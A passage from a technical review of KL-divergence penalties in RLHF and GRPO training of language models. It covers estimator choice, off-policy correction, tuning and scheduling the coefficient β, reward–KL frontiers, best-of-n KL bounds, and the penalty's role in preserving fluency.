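But these comparisons use the same β, which need not keep each policy equally close to the reference model. Larger values of β lowered accuracy with both stable configurations, so k1 in the reward could have gained some of its advantage by restraining the policy less. The policy trained with k3 in the loss did have a lower forward KL from the reference model and a higher entropy. But a penalty that acts on the forward KL would be expected to lower it, and Shah and colleagues say these measurements don't directly explain the difference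 in performance.

Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against the KL reached. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same MATH problems, and the correct per-token gradient and k3 in the loss produced similar curves. They suggest this happened because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal.

The two methods differed much more when Tang and Munos started with two models that were far apart. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL, with no reward to maximize. With k3 in the loss, the KL hardly fell. The correct per-token gradient reduced it, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster, especially with techniques to lower its variance. The experiment shows that the estimator can matter when the KL is large, but not how much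 it matters in ordinary RLHF, which also has a reward.

### Samples from an older policy

The formulas so far assume that the current policy generated the text. But training often takes several gradient steps on one batch, so the samples come from a slightly older policy. Asynchronous systems widen this gap by generating new text while training continues. Zhang (2026) adds in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same text, even with identical parameters.

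The standard correction weights each sample by $w$, the ratio of new to old probability that PPO clips. If a token had a probability of 0.4 when the old policy sampled it and has 0.5 now, its weight is 1.25. PPO already applies this ratio to the reward, so a penalty included in the reward is weighted too. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's penalty omits the weight and proposes replacing $k_3$ with $w\,k_3$.

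The weight also corrects the gradient. Because $w$ depends on the current policy, differentiating $w\,k_3$ produces both terms of the KL gradient. In the example with A and B, they sum to the correct value, 0.250 + 0.025 = 0.275. This works even when the samples are fresh and every weight equals 1, because the weight's derivative is still nonzero.

DeepSeek applied this correction to a large model, multiplying k3 by the ratio (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). Its reason is the one Liu and colleagues' factors suggest. When a sampled token is much less probable under the policy than under the reference model, the uncorrected gradient gives it an unbounded weight, and the resulting noisy updates degrade later samples. DeepSeek presents the correction with three other measures to stabilize training and does not isolate its effect there. Zhang and colleagues report up to 6 percentage points more accuracy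 on competition mathematics than DAPO, a method without a KL penalty, but their method also changes the clipping and periodically updates the reference model.

Both corrections work token by token, so they leave out the effect on later tokens. An exact correction for the whole response would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, but Shah and colleagues note that this product has high variance for long texts.

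Shah and colleagues also ran their four configurations asynchronously, with no exact correction. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, at three levels of delay, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at one. Using k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized some runs that were unstable without a penalty. The other two configurations were unstable again. In the final tests of the model trained on MATH, k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss. These results show that a penalty with a biased gradient can still stabilize training on old samples, as long as it pulls the policy toward the reference model.

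### Reading claims about "the KL penalty"

To judge whether the penalty helped in a published experiment, a reader has to know what the code computed, and the printed objective is not enough to establish that. *DeepTool* (2026), a study of models that use tools, includes k3 in its objective but lists β as 0, so its runs had no reference penalty. An estimator's name can also mislead. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an option called k3+ in the training library verl that takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2.

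A penalty that uses k1 in the loss is mathematically expected to make no difference, so an experiment that finds no difference with it is not evidence about a working penalty. A collapse with k3 in the reward is likewise poor evidence against the reference penalty in general. Results with k3 in the loss, the usual GRPO setup, concern a per-token forward KL. They probably carry over to the reverse KL when the policy stays close to the reference model, but there is much less reason to expect this after a long run that moves the policy far from it.

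The value of β is not comparable between penalties placed in the reward and penalties placed in the loss either. GRPO commonly divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses but leaves the penalty in the loss unscaled. If half the responses in a group are correct and rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division changes the balance between reward and penalty as much as halving β would. When the penalty is in the reward, the normalization scales both together.

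*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises researchers to report which estimator they used and whether they put it in the reward or the loss. It also advises keeping the penalty in the reward until libraries adopt the weighted k3. Reporting the measured KL from the reference model is also useful, because k1 and k3 can estimate it accurately on fresh samples even when their gradients fail to control it. InstructGPT and earlier RLHF work used k1 in the reward, whereas many later experiments on mathematics used k3 in the loss. Where the two bodies of work disagree about the penalty, the disagreement could come from these different implementations, or from the different tasks and rewards.

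## Choosing and scheduling the coefficient

The coefficient β is measured in points of reward per nat of KL. Moving further from the reference model improves the objective as long as another nat adds more than β points of reward, so at the optimum the marginal gain is exactly β points per nat. A lower β lets the policy go on to changes that earn less reward per nat.

### Why a bare value says little

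The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward then has a KL of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ from the reference. At β = 0.05, that is 200 nats if $s$ is 1 and 50 if $s$ is 0.5. The formula predicts the actual KL poorly, because real rewards don't stay normal so far into the tail and training often stops short of the optimum.

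The formula predicts more accurately how the KL changes with β. Stiennon and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter summarizers with the same reward model and starting model. The KL reached 3.8 nats at β = 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19.0 at 0.05. Halving β multiplied the KL by five, compared with the formula's prediction of four.

The effect of β also depends on whether the code sums or averages the log-ratio over tokens. *Safe RLHF* (2023) shows the common arrangement for PPO, which subtracts β times each token's log-ratio from that token's reward and adds the reward model's score only at the last token. For a 500-token response with a total log-ratio of 20, the total penalty is 0.4 points at β = 0.02. If the code instead subtracted β times the average log-ratio per token, the penalty would be 0.0008 points, and β would have to be 500 times larger to have the same effect.

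GRPO's original loss divides both the KL penalty and the reward term by the response's length, which leaves the balance between them unchanged. However, for a long response, a KL logged as a per-token average is hundreds of times smaller than the sum. The effect of β also depends on the KL estimator, since k1 in the loss has no average effect at any β and k3 in the loss leads to a different optimum.

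### A controller that aims at a KL

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

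The error $e_t$ is the relative distance from the target, limited to 20% in either direction. With a target of 10 nats and a current β of 0.05, a measured KL of 14 gives a relative error of 0.4, which the clip reduces to 0.2, and β rises by 2% to 0.051. If the next measurement is 9, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1% to about 0.0505. No update can change β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

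Other controllers change the coefficient faster than Ziegler's. Lambert traces the idea to the adaptive variant of PPO, which doubled or halved its coefficient to keep the KL near a target. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), which trains Llama 3.2 models with GRPO for scientific argumentation, multiplies or divides β by 1.5 whenever the KL is more than 20% away from a target of 0.03, and keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15. (The target is presumably a per-token average, since 0.03 nats for a whole response would allow almost no change.) Five increases take β from its lower limit to its upper one, while Ziegler's controller would need about 100. Once β reaches 0.15, the KL can keep rising above the target.

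A KL budget has an advantage over a fixed β when the reward's scale is unknown. If all rewards double, the controller has to double β to hold the same KL, and the optimal policy at that KL does not change. A budget also allows a fair comparison between runs, which was its original purpose.

The controller can weaken the penalty too much early in a run. The KL starts at zero, so β shrinks by 2% per update until the KL reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, β falls to 13% of its initial value, and the penalty is weakest just as the KL approaches the target. The target also stays the same whether or not the last few nats of KL improved the policy. If it applies to the whole response, doubling the response length halves the KL allowed per token.

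Lambert describes a return to small constant coefficients, or to no penalty at all in many recipes with verifiable rewards. A rewrite of the training library TRL removed its adaptive controller, and open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss. Convenience seems a likelier explanation for this shift than a decisive experiment against controllers.

 

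*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) shows that a constant β can achieve much of what the controller does. Its developers chose β ad hoc to reach a KL range they considered reasonable, and used 0.02 for most runs after trying 0.01 and 0.03. Once a few runs have shown which constant gives a suitable KL, a controller mostly adds settings to tune. There is even less reason for a strict KL budget with verifiable rewards, because they are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

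### Published values

The coefficients for learned rewards in the table below range from 0.005 to 0.1. The lowest come from *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's family of open chat models, which uses half the β for the larger models that it uses for the smaller ones. Among recent experiments, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports both its coefficients and the rewards they apply to.

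| System or experiment | β | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 0.1 | Learned reward with mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's samples |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0.03 | Same scaling |
| Stiennon and colleagues, final models | 0.05 | Learned reward; KL of 18 nats (1.3B) and 14 nats (6.7B) |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | 0.02 in most runs | Learned reward, centered at zero on human demonstrations |
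| InstructGPT | 0.02 | Learned reward |
| *Llama 2*, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | Learned reward, whitened |
| *Llama 2*, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | Learned reward, whitened |
| Ackermann and colleagues, school mathematics | 0.05 | Up to 2 points for correctness and 3 for format; penalty in the loss |
| *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* | 0.02 to 0.15, adaptive | Rewards standardized in each batch; GRPO |

Few rows share a reward scale, so the column of values does not show penalties weakening. Centering a reward at zero, as the book summarizer does, leaves its scale unchanged. Whitening also divides the reward by its standard deviation, which sets the scale, and *Llama 2* gives balance with the KL penalty as one reason for whitening.

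Ziegler's summarizers and the Llama 2 models are therefore the closest to comparable, and the penalty per nat is 3 to 20 times lower for Llama 2. That ratio overstates how much less the penalty constrains Llama 2, because the same drift per token adds up to more nats in a longer response. Ziegler's summaries had at most 75 tokens, and a chat response can be many times longer.

### Choosing β by its results

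Developers can't use the training reward to choose β, because the expected reward at the optimum never falls as β gets smaller, so they need another measure of quality. Ouyang and colleagues used human ratings of InstructGPT's responses and found that coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, while the best were around 0.01 to 0.02. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used a gold reward model, a separate scorer that stands in for human judgment, and chose 0.02 and 0.03 after a small search because that model's scores were improving there.

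The best value of β depends on how well the reward model withstands optimization. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) varied β with 13B and 70B reward models. With the 13B model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank. With the 70B model, it dropped less and reached a higher score at a smaller β than with the 13B model. This fits Llama 2's lower coefficients for its larger models, although model size is not the same as reward model quality.

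The best β also depends on the test. In the same experiments, a lower β raised scores on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges responses, but lowered them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so AlpacaEval partly measured how well the policy had optimized its own reward. A developer who tuned β on AlpacaEval alone would have chosen too small a value for a general assistant.

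More recently, Ackermann and colleagues compared β = 0.05 with β = 0 on GSM8K, using small Qwen 2.5 models. When the reward came from a rule that checked the final answer, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.4% accuracy with the penalty and 72.9% without it. When another language model judged correctness instead, accuracy was 55.5% with the penalty and 1.9% without it, so the penalty's effect depended heavily on the reward. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model with the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered accuracy by about 8 points, from 52.1% to 44.2%. They had taken the value 0.05 from other experiments without tuning it, so a smaller one might have lowered accuracy less.

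### Changing β during training

A schedule changes β according to a preset plan rather than in response to the measured KL. Ackermann and colleagues tested a decreasing schedule on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarized Reddit posts. They divided the initial β by 2 in the second stage of training, by 3 in the third, and so on, while keeping the reference model fixed.

They designed this schedule as a control for another method, which replaces the reference model with the current policy at the end of each stage. If every stage reached its optimum, the two would produce the same policy, because tilting $k$ times by $e^{r/\beta}$ multiplies the original reference by $e^{kr/\beta}$, the tilt for a coefficient of $\beta/k$. (The identity holds for the reverse KL. Their code puts TRL's standard estimate in the loss, so it may hold only roughly there.)

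The falling schedule clearly beat a constant β when a gold reward model scored the summaries, but it did not match replacing the reference model. The optimum depends only on the final β, so the path of training must account for at least part of these differences. In Dymetman's toy experiment, starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced collapse, which also suggests that the path matters. The falling schedule was tested on only one small model and one task, so the result provides little evidence about how fast β should fall in other settings.

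### Different coefficients for prompts and tokens

Some training code already varies the effective β by prompt, even if unintentionally. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation but doesn't divide a penalty in the loss, so the coefficient relative to the raw reward is β times that deviation. This is 0.5β when four of eight responses are correct and about 0.33β when only one is. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the reward term vanishes and only the penalty acts, pulling the policy toward the reference model.

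Among prompts that still provide a signal, this makes the restraint weakest on those where success is rare or nearly universal. Weak restraint is useful on a hard problem that needs a new approach, but there is less reason for it on a problem the policy almost always solves. Dr. GRPO, the variant Ackermann and colleagues use, removes the division. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* standardizes over a whole batch, which gives all the prompts in that batch a common scale.

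A coefficient can also vary by token. Write $s$ for the prompt and the text so far, and $\beta_s$ for the coefficient at that position. Working backward from the end of the response gives the optimal probability of the next token:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s)\,e^{V(s,y_t)/\beta_s},$$

where $V(s,y_t)$ is the best expected reward, minus later penalties, that the policy can obtain after choosing $y_t$. With one β throughout, these probabilities multiply to the tilted reference. With a smaller $\beta_s$ at some positions, the reward has more influence there and the reference model has less.

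*Ignore the KL Penalty!*, the 2025 study of addition, applies this idea by modifying the penalty to favor exploration on "critical tokens", which strongly affect whether the final answer is right. Addition suits this approach because a single digit can decide the outcome. In open-ended text, it is much harder to identify in advance which tokens should have a looser penalty.

### Changing β after training

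Sweeping β normally requires a training run for each value. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) approximates the results of the other runs by mixing the outputs of one trained policy and its reference model.

The method follows from the tilted reference. Suppose training at β reached its optimum, $\pi_\beta$. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is proportional to $\pi_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each prompt. The optimum at a desired coefficient $\beta'$ needs the factor $e^{r/\beta'}$, which is $e^{r/\beta}$ raised to the power $\beta/\beta'$. Substituting gives

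$$\pi_{\beta'}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_\beta(y\mid x)^{\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\beta}{\beta'}.$$

The formula no longer contains the reward, so no reward model is needed. Liu and colleagues generate text by applying the same mixture to each next token, which amounts to adding $\lambda$ times the trained model's logits to $1-\lambda$ times the reference model's. For a policy trained at β = 0.1, a weight of $\lambda$ = 0.5 approximates training at β = 0.2, and a weight of 2 approximates training at β = 0.05. Weights above 1 extrapolate beyond the trained policy.

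Applying the mixture token by token is an approximation because the value $V$ of a token depends on β. The exact policy at $\beta'$ requires $V$ at $\beta'$, but the trained model's logits contain $V$ at the old β. For example, suppose the policy was trained at β = 1 and the reference model starts a response with A or B with equal probability. B always leads to a reward of 1, while A leads to a reward of 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise.

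| Desired β | Weight λ | Exact probability of starting with A | Probability from mixing logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

At β = 0.5, a policy that starts with A can nearly always finish well, so A becomes the better opening. Mixing logits gives the correct probabilities for the last token, because no later tokens affect its value. But the probabilities it gives for the opening are still based on how the policy finished at β = 1.

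Liu and colleagues checked the approximation on a T5-Large summarizer, a small model by 2024 standards, trained at β = 0.1. They tried mixing weights from 0.5 to 10 and trained separate models at the corresponding coefficients. With PaLM 2 as the judge, win rates from mixing and retraining mostly agreed, even at weights above 1, and both indicated that a β below 0.1 would work better. They also measured how often a model gives the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability than the rejected one. On this measure, the gap between the mixed and retrained models widened as the weight grew.

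Large weights also produced broken text. At a weight of 5, a model asked to rewrite arguments as prose copied them verbatim with stray characters. Without retraining a model at that β, there is no way to tell how much of this came from the approximation and how much from a penalty that really was too weak. The derivation also assumes that training reached its optimum, which it may not have.

Mixing doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find promising values and then retraining at those. They did this with Zephyr-7B, a 2023 chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, stayed near their peak at a weight of 0.5, so they retrained the model at β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original, and 30.0% on GSM8K, compared with 12.7%.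 The supervised model that both started from scored 36.5% on GSM8K.

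## Reward–KL frontiers as a way to compare methods

Changing β trades reward against distance from the reference model. A reward–KL frontier plots this trade-off as the highest reward a method reaches at each KL. Researchers draw one by training at several values of β, evaluating checkpoints along a run, or averaging a trained model's weights with the initial ones in different proportions. They use frontiers to compare methods because a reward score alone partly reflects how far the policy moved.

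### The best possible frontier

No policy can lie above the curve that the tilted references trace as β varies. The tilted reference for a given β maximizes reward minus β times KL. Any other policy with the same KL has the same penalty, so it can't have a higher reward. The curve's slope at each point is β, so it is steep near the reference model and flatter further out. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states the problem with a limit on KL instead of a penalty, which leads to the same curve.

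In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the tilted reference at β = 1 has an average reward of 0.32 at a KL of 0.12 nats. A policy that moves probability only from the worst response to the middle one has an average reward of 0.28 at the same KL. At β = 0.2, the tilted reference has an average reward of 1.94. Both tilted references are optimal for their KL, and the same method could produce them with two values of β, so the gap between 0.32 and 1.94 doesn't show that the second came from a better method.

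### Why reward rises with the square root of KL

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) observed that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. A small-change expansion explains why. Write the policy as

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\big[1+\delta\,h(y)\big],$$

where $h$ is the direction of the change and $\delta$ its size. The average of $h$ under the reference model is zero, so the probabilities still add up to 1. For small $\delta$,

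$$\text{gain in reward}=\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[h\,r],\qquad \mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[h^2].$$

The KL has no term proportional to $\delta$ because it is at its minimum, zero, when the policy equals the reference model. Doubling the change therefore doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL. Eliminating $\delta$ gives

$$\text{gain}\approx\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

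where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model and $\rho$ is the correlation between $h$ and the reward. Tilting changes probabilities in proportion to reward, so its correlation is 1. Moving probability only from the worst response to the middle one has a correlation of 0.83, so that policy's curve starts out 83% as steep.

Comparing raw reward scores can be misleading when runs differ in KL. If reward gain grows with the square root of KL, a run with four times the KL of another should have about twice the gain, even if the methods are equally good.

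Further from the reference model, the relation depends on how the rewards are distributed. It is exact for tilted references if the rewards are normally distributed. In the three-response example, where high rewards are rare, it predicts gains of 0.17 at β = 1 and 1.00 at β = 0.2, but the true gains are 0.21 and 1.83. If the rewards are bounded, the curve must eventually flatten.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show that the reward gain of a tilted reference is exactly β times the sum of its reverse and forward KL. They say this disproves the claim that gain scales with the square root of KL, for which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites earlier evidence from both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The formula does rule out square-root scaling as a universal law, but it reduces to that scaling near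 the reference model, where the two KLs are almost equal. Earlier theory also bounds the gain above by a multiple of √KL whenever the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n produces a frontier without any training, as n varies. Its KL has a simple formula if the reference model rarely repeats a response and no two responses have equal rewards. Let $u$ be a response's reward rank among the reference model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single sample, $u$ is uniform. For the best of n samples, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The KL is the average log of that density:

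$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The result does not depend on the prompt, the length of the response or the scale of the reward. Under the same assumptions, the best of n samples beats a fresh sample from the reference model with probability $n/(n+1)$. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) also derives the highest win rate any policy can reach at a given KL. The last column of the table uses this formula.

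| n | KL (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The difference is largest at n = 2 and stays below one percentage point. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n covers only the low end of the range that reinforcement learning reaches. Best-of-n would need about 3 million samples per prompt to match the 14 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' larger summarizer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that the two methods also use KL differently, so equal KL need not mean equal optimization of the reward.

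Many papers treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has the higher reward. Even if best-of-n always returned the better output, its KL divergence from the reference model would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

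The formula fails because it assumes every sample is a new candidate, but a repeated response adds nothing. It is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, which is usually true for long, open-ended text. It can be far off when the reference model would produce the winning response several times in n samples. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Beirami and colleagues found it loose at around n = 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?". They propose an estimator that also uses the winning response's probability under the reference model. In their tests, it closely matched the true KL.

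Published best-of-n curves that use the formula therefore make best-of-n look less efficient than it is, because they overstate its KL. In the three-response example, best-of-4 has an average reward of 0.38. The formula gives it a KL of 0.64 nats, where the frontier reward is 0.68, so it looks very inefficient. Its true KL is 0.22 nats, where the frontier reward is 0.41, only 0.03 higher than that of best-of-4.

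Even in this tiny example, best-of-n is close to the frontier, but not on it. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-n and the frontier coincide in the limit, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text. They also compared best-of-n with the tilted reference that has the same KL, using random distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL between the two was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, it was still below 0.5 nats. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* examines whether the equivalence holds when each token depends on the one before.

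The comparison also depends on whether the vertical axis shows win rate or expected reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that, among methods that only sample and score responses, best-of-n has nearly the best possible guarantee on win rate, but more elaborate methods have better guarantees on expected reward. This is consistent with the near-optimal curves, because a guarantee has to cover unfavorable cases that may never arise with a particular model and reward.

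### DPO and PPO on movie reviews

The best-known use of a frontier is in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb movie reviews and used the result as the reference model. The task was to write a positive continuation of a review's opening. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labeled the preference pairs for training.

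"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" compares methods across 22 training runs, varying the target KL from 3 to 12 nats for PPO and β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. Every 100 steps, it measures the average true reward, given by a classifier, and the KL for whole responses on test prompts. DPO had the highest reward at every KL. It even outperformed a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores, although DPO saw only preference pairs.

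That last comparison is the most informative. PPO with the true reward would reach the best possible frontier if fully optimized, so its shortfall must come from incomplete training, not a poor reward model. The experiment is good evidence that this PPO setup optimized poorly, but it covers only one easy task and a model that was small even in 2023. Rafailov and colleagues didn't plot the best possible frontier, so their figure doesn't show how far DPO was from it.

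"Direct Preference Optimization" also covers two more realistic tasks, summarization and dialogue, but these had no true reward, so it reports win rates judged by GPT-4 instead. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. These win rates do not control for KL.

### Frontiers in 2025 and 2026

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the missing upper limit on reward at a given KL for two other tasks. They drew 10,000 responses per prompt from the reference model, scored them with a reward model, and reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the reward and KL of the tilted reference at each β. They compared this limit with best-of-n, PPO and GRPO. The table gives the largest gain in reward within the KL range that the limit covers, which extends to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 nats for summaries.

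| | Safety (Zephyr-7B) | Reddit summaries (Pythia-1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

At high KL, best-of-n nearly matches the limit partly because of how the limit is estimated. An estimate from 10,000 samples can't exceed the reward of the best sample or a KL of ln 10,000 (about 9.2 nats), and best-of-10,000 also returns the best of 10,000 samples. But best-of-n also stayed close to the limit at lower KL, where this explanation doesn't apply.

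Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that PPO and GRPO fall short of best-of-n because of a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning. The gap is large, but best-of-n has an advantage unrelated to optimization. It scores up to 10,000 candidates for each test prompt, while a trained policy has to answer a new prompt with one sample.

Comparisons among reinforcement learning methods are less consistent. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* varied the KL coefficient for PPO and for its own method, KLQ, which learns the value of each possible next token. The two methods' reward–KL curves were very similar on both summarization and dialogue, and the paper attributes most of the differences to noise. The default settings had been tuned for PPO, which gave it some advantage.

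*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) swept β and found its new method, DAR, ahead on every dataset. However, DAR penalizes distance from a blend of the initial model and the current policy, and the paper plots DAR's KL from that blend. This probably understates how far DAR moved from the initial model, because a policy is always close to its own recent version.

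*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) compares methods at a single operating point each, over three seeds. Its method, RGPO, had the highest reward and a KL of 0.364, compared with 0.434 for PPO and 0.778 for GRPO. A larger β for PPO would be unlikely to close the gap, because it would normally lower PPO's reward, which was already below RGPO's, but a better-tuned PPO might close it.

The ranking of best-of-n above PPO has held up, and Beirami and colleagues cite several earlier studies with the same result. The newer papers did not retest the ranking of DPO above PPO. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left DPO out because it has no explicit reward model, and *Beyond Importance Sampling* includes it only as a reference point for KL. The developers of new reinforcement learning methods ran their own comparisons with PPO, and their results range from a tie to a clear lead over it.

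### Pitfalls in reading a frontier

**Proxy or gold reward.** Most frontiers plot the proxy reward, which is the score from the reward model that the policy trained on. Suppose the example's rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are proxy rewards, and the third response's true, or gold, reward is −1. As β falls from very large values to 1 and then 0.2, the average proxy reward keeps rising, but the average gold reward goes from 0.08 to 0.14 and then to −0.88. A method that follows the proxy frontier perfectly would therefore look best on the plot while giving the worst responses.

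*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives the general formula for gold reward along such a curve and shows how easily large errors arise. In its example, people compare the best response with one inferior response 1,000 times and with another only once. The single comparison favors the inferior response 27% of the time. When it does, a reward model that fits the data exactly scores that response infinitely higher than the best one. The movie review experiment avoided this problem because its classifier defined what counted as good.

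Sampling error affects both axes of a reward–KL plot. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* smoothed its curves, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the two highest-scoring PPO summarization runs out of their main figure because they were too noisy, which lowered the best PPO gain shown from 0.214 to 0.187. The estimated reward limit is also uncertain at high KL, where a few high-reward samples dominate the average, and estimates from 10 or 100 samples were too low.

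Whether KL is measured per response or per token can matter even more. A KL of 0.43 nats is small for a whole response, about the same as for best-of-3 sampling, but very large as a per-token average over a long response.

Longer responses accumulate more KL, and they may also score higher if the reward model or judge favors length. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, with a simple prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. But length can also change a lot while KL stays small. If the reference model gives a long answer one time in ten, a policy that always gives one, and otherwise keeps the reference model's probabilities, has a KL of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that their KL estimates did not reflect. Plotting length alongside reward and KL would reveal both problems.

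Unequal tuning can skew a comparison of frontiers. A frontier keeps the best result at each KL, so a method with more runs has more chances to reach a high point. In the safety experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO at β = 0.05 gained 1.908 with one learning rate and 0.918 with a rate three times as high, with the other listed settings unchanged.

A frontier plotted from one run's checkpoints may differ from one plotted from the endpoints of separate runs at different β. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plotted checkpoints and found that standard RLHF traced a hook, because the KL overshot its target and then fell as training converged. Stopping the run when it first reached the target KL would have ended training too early.

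**Abilities the frontier doesn't measure.** Beirami and colleagues take a small KL to mean that the policy has largely kept the reference model's capabilities. But the KL is an average over the policy's responses to a particular set of prompts, so it doesn't directly measure behavior on other prompts. It also counts changes in probability regardless of their importance. If the reference model uses a response style 1% of the time and the policy always uses it, with nothing else changed, the KL is at most 4.6 nats, whether the style is a polite greeting or a refusal to answer. Gui and colleagues note that policies with the same KL can behave in radically different ways. Two methods at the same point on a frontier could therefore differ greatly in mathematics or factual recall, and only separate tests of those abilities would reveal the difference.

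## Fluency and abilities kept from earlier training

A reward usually measures only part of what people want from a response, and developers have relied on the KL penalty to protect the rest, including readable language and skills that the training prompts rarely require, such as translation. The experimental evidence that it does so is much stronger for language than for skills.

### Degenerate text that scores well

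Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a policy trained without the KL penalty, and the samples are gibberish even when an entropy bonus replaces the penalty. In a related experiment, the reward was the log-odds that a continuation was positive, as estimated by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Among policies trained with the penalty, those that moved further from the reference model earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

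The failure of the entropy bonus helps explain what protects fluency. Entropy rewards any varied text, even random words, so the protection must come from the penalty's other term, the text's log-probability under the reference model. *RIFF* (2024), a study of models that rephrase inputs, calls this term a grammar reward. Its paraphrase generator also produced degenerate text during reinforcement learning. Besides the penalty, *RIFF* tested drawing training samples from the fixed pretrained paraphraser, so that updates used text from a model that was still fluent.

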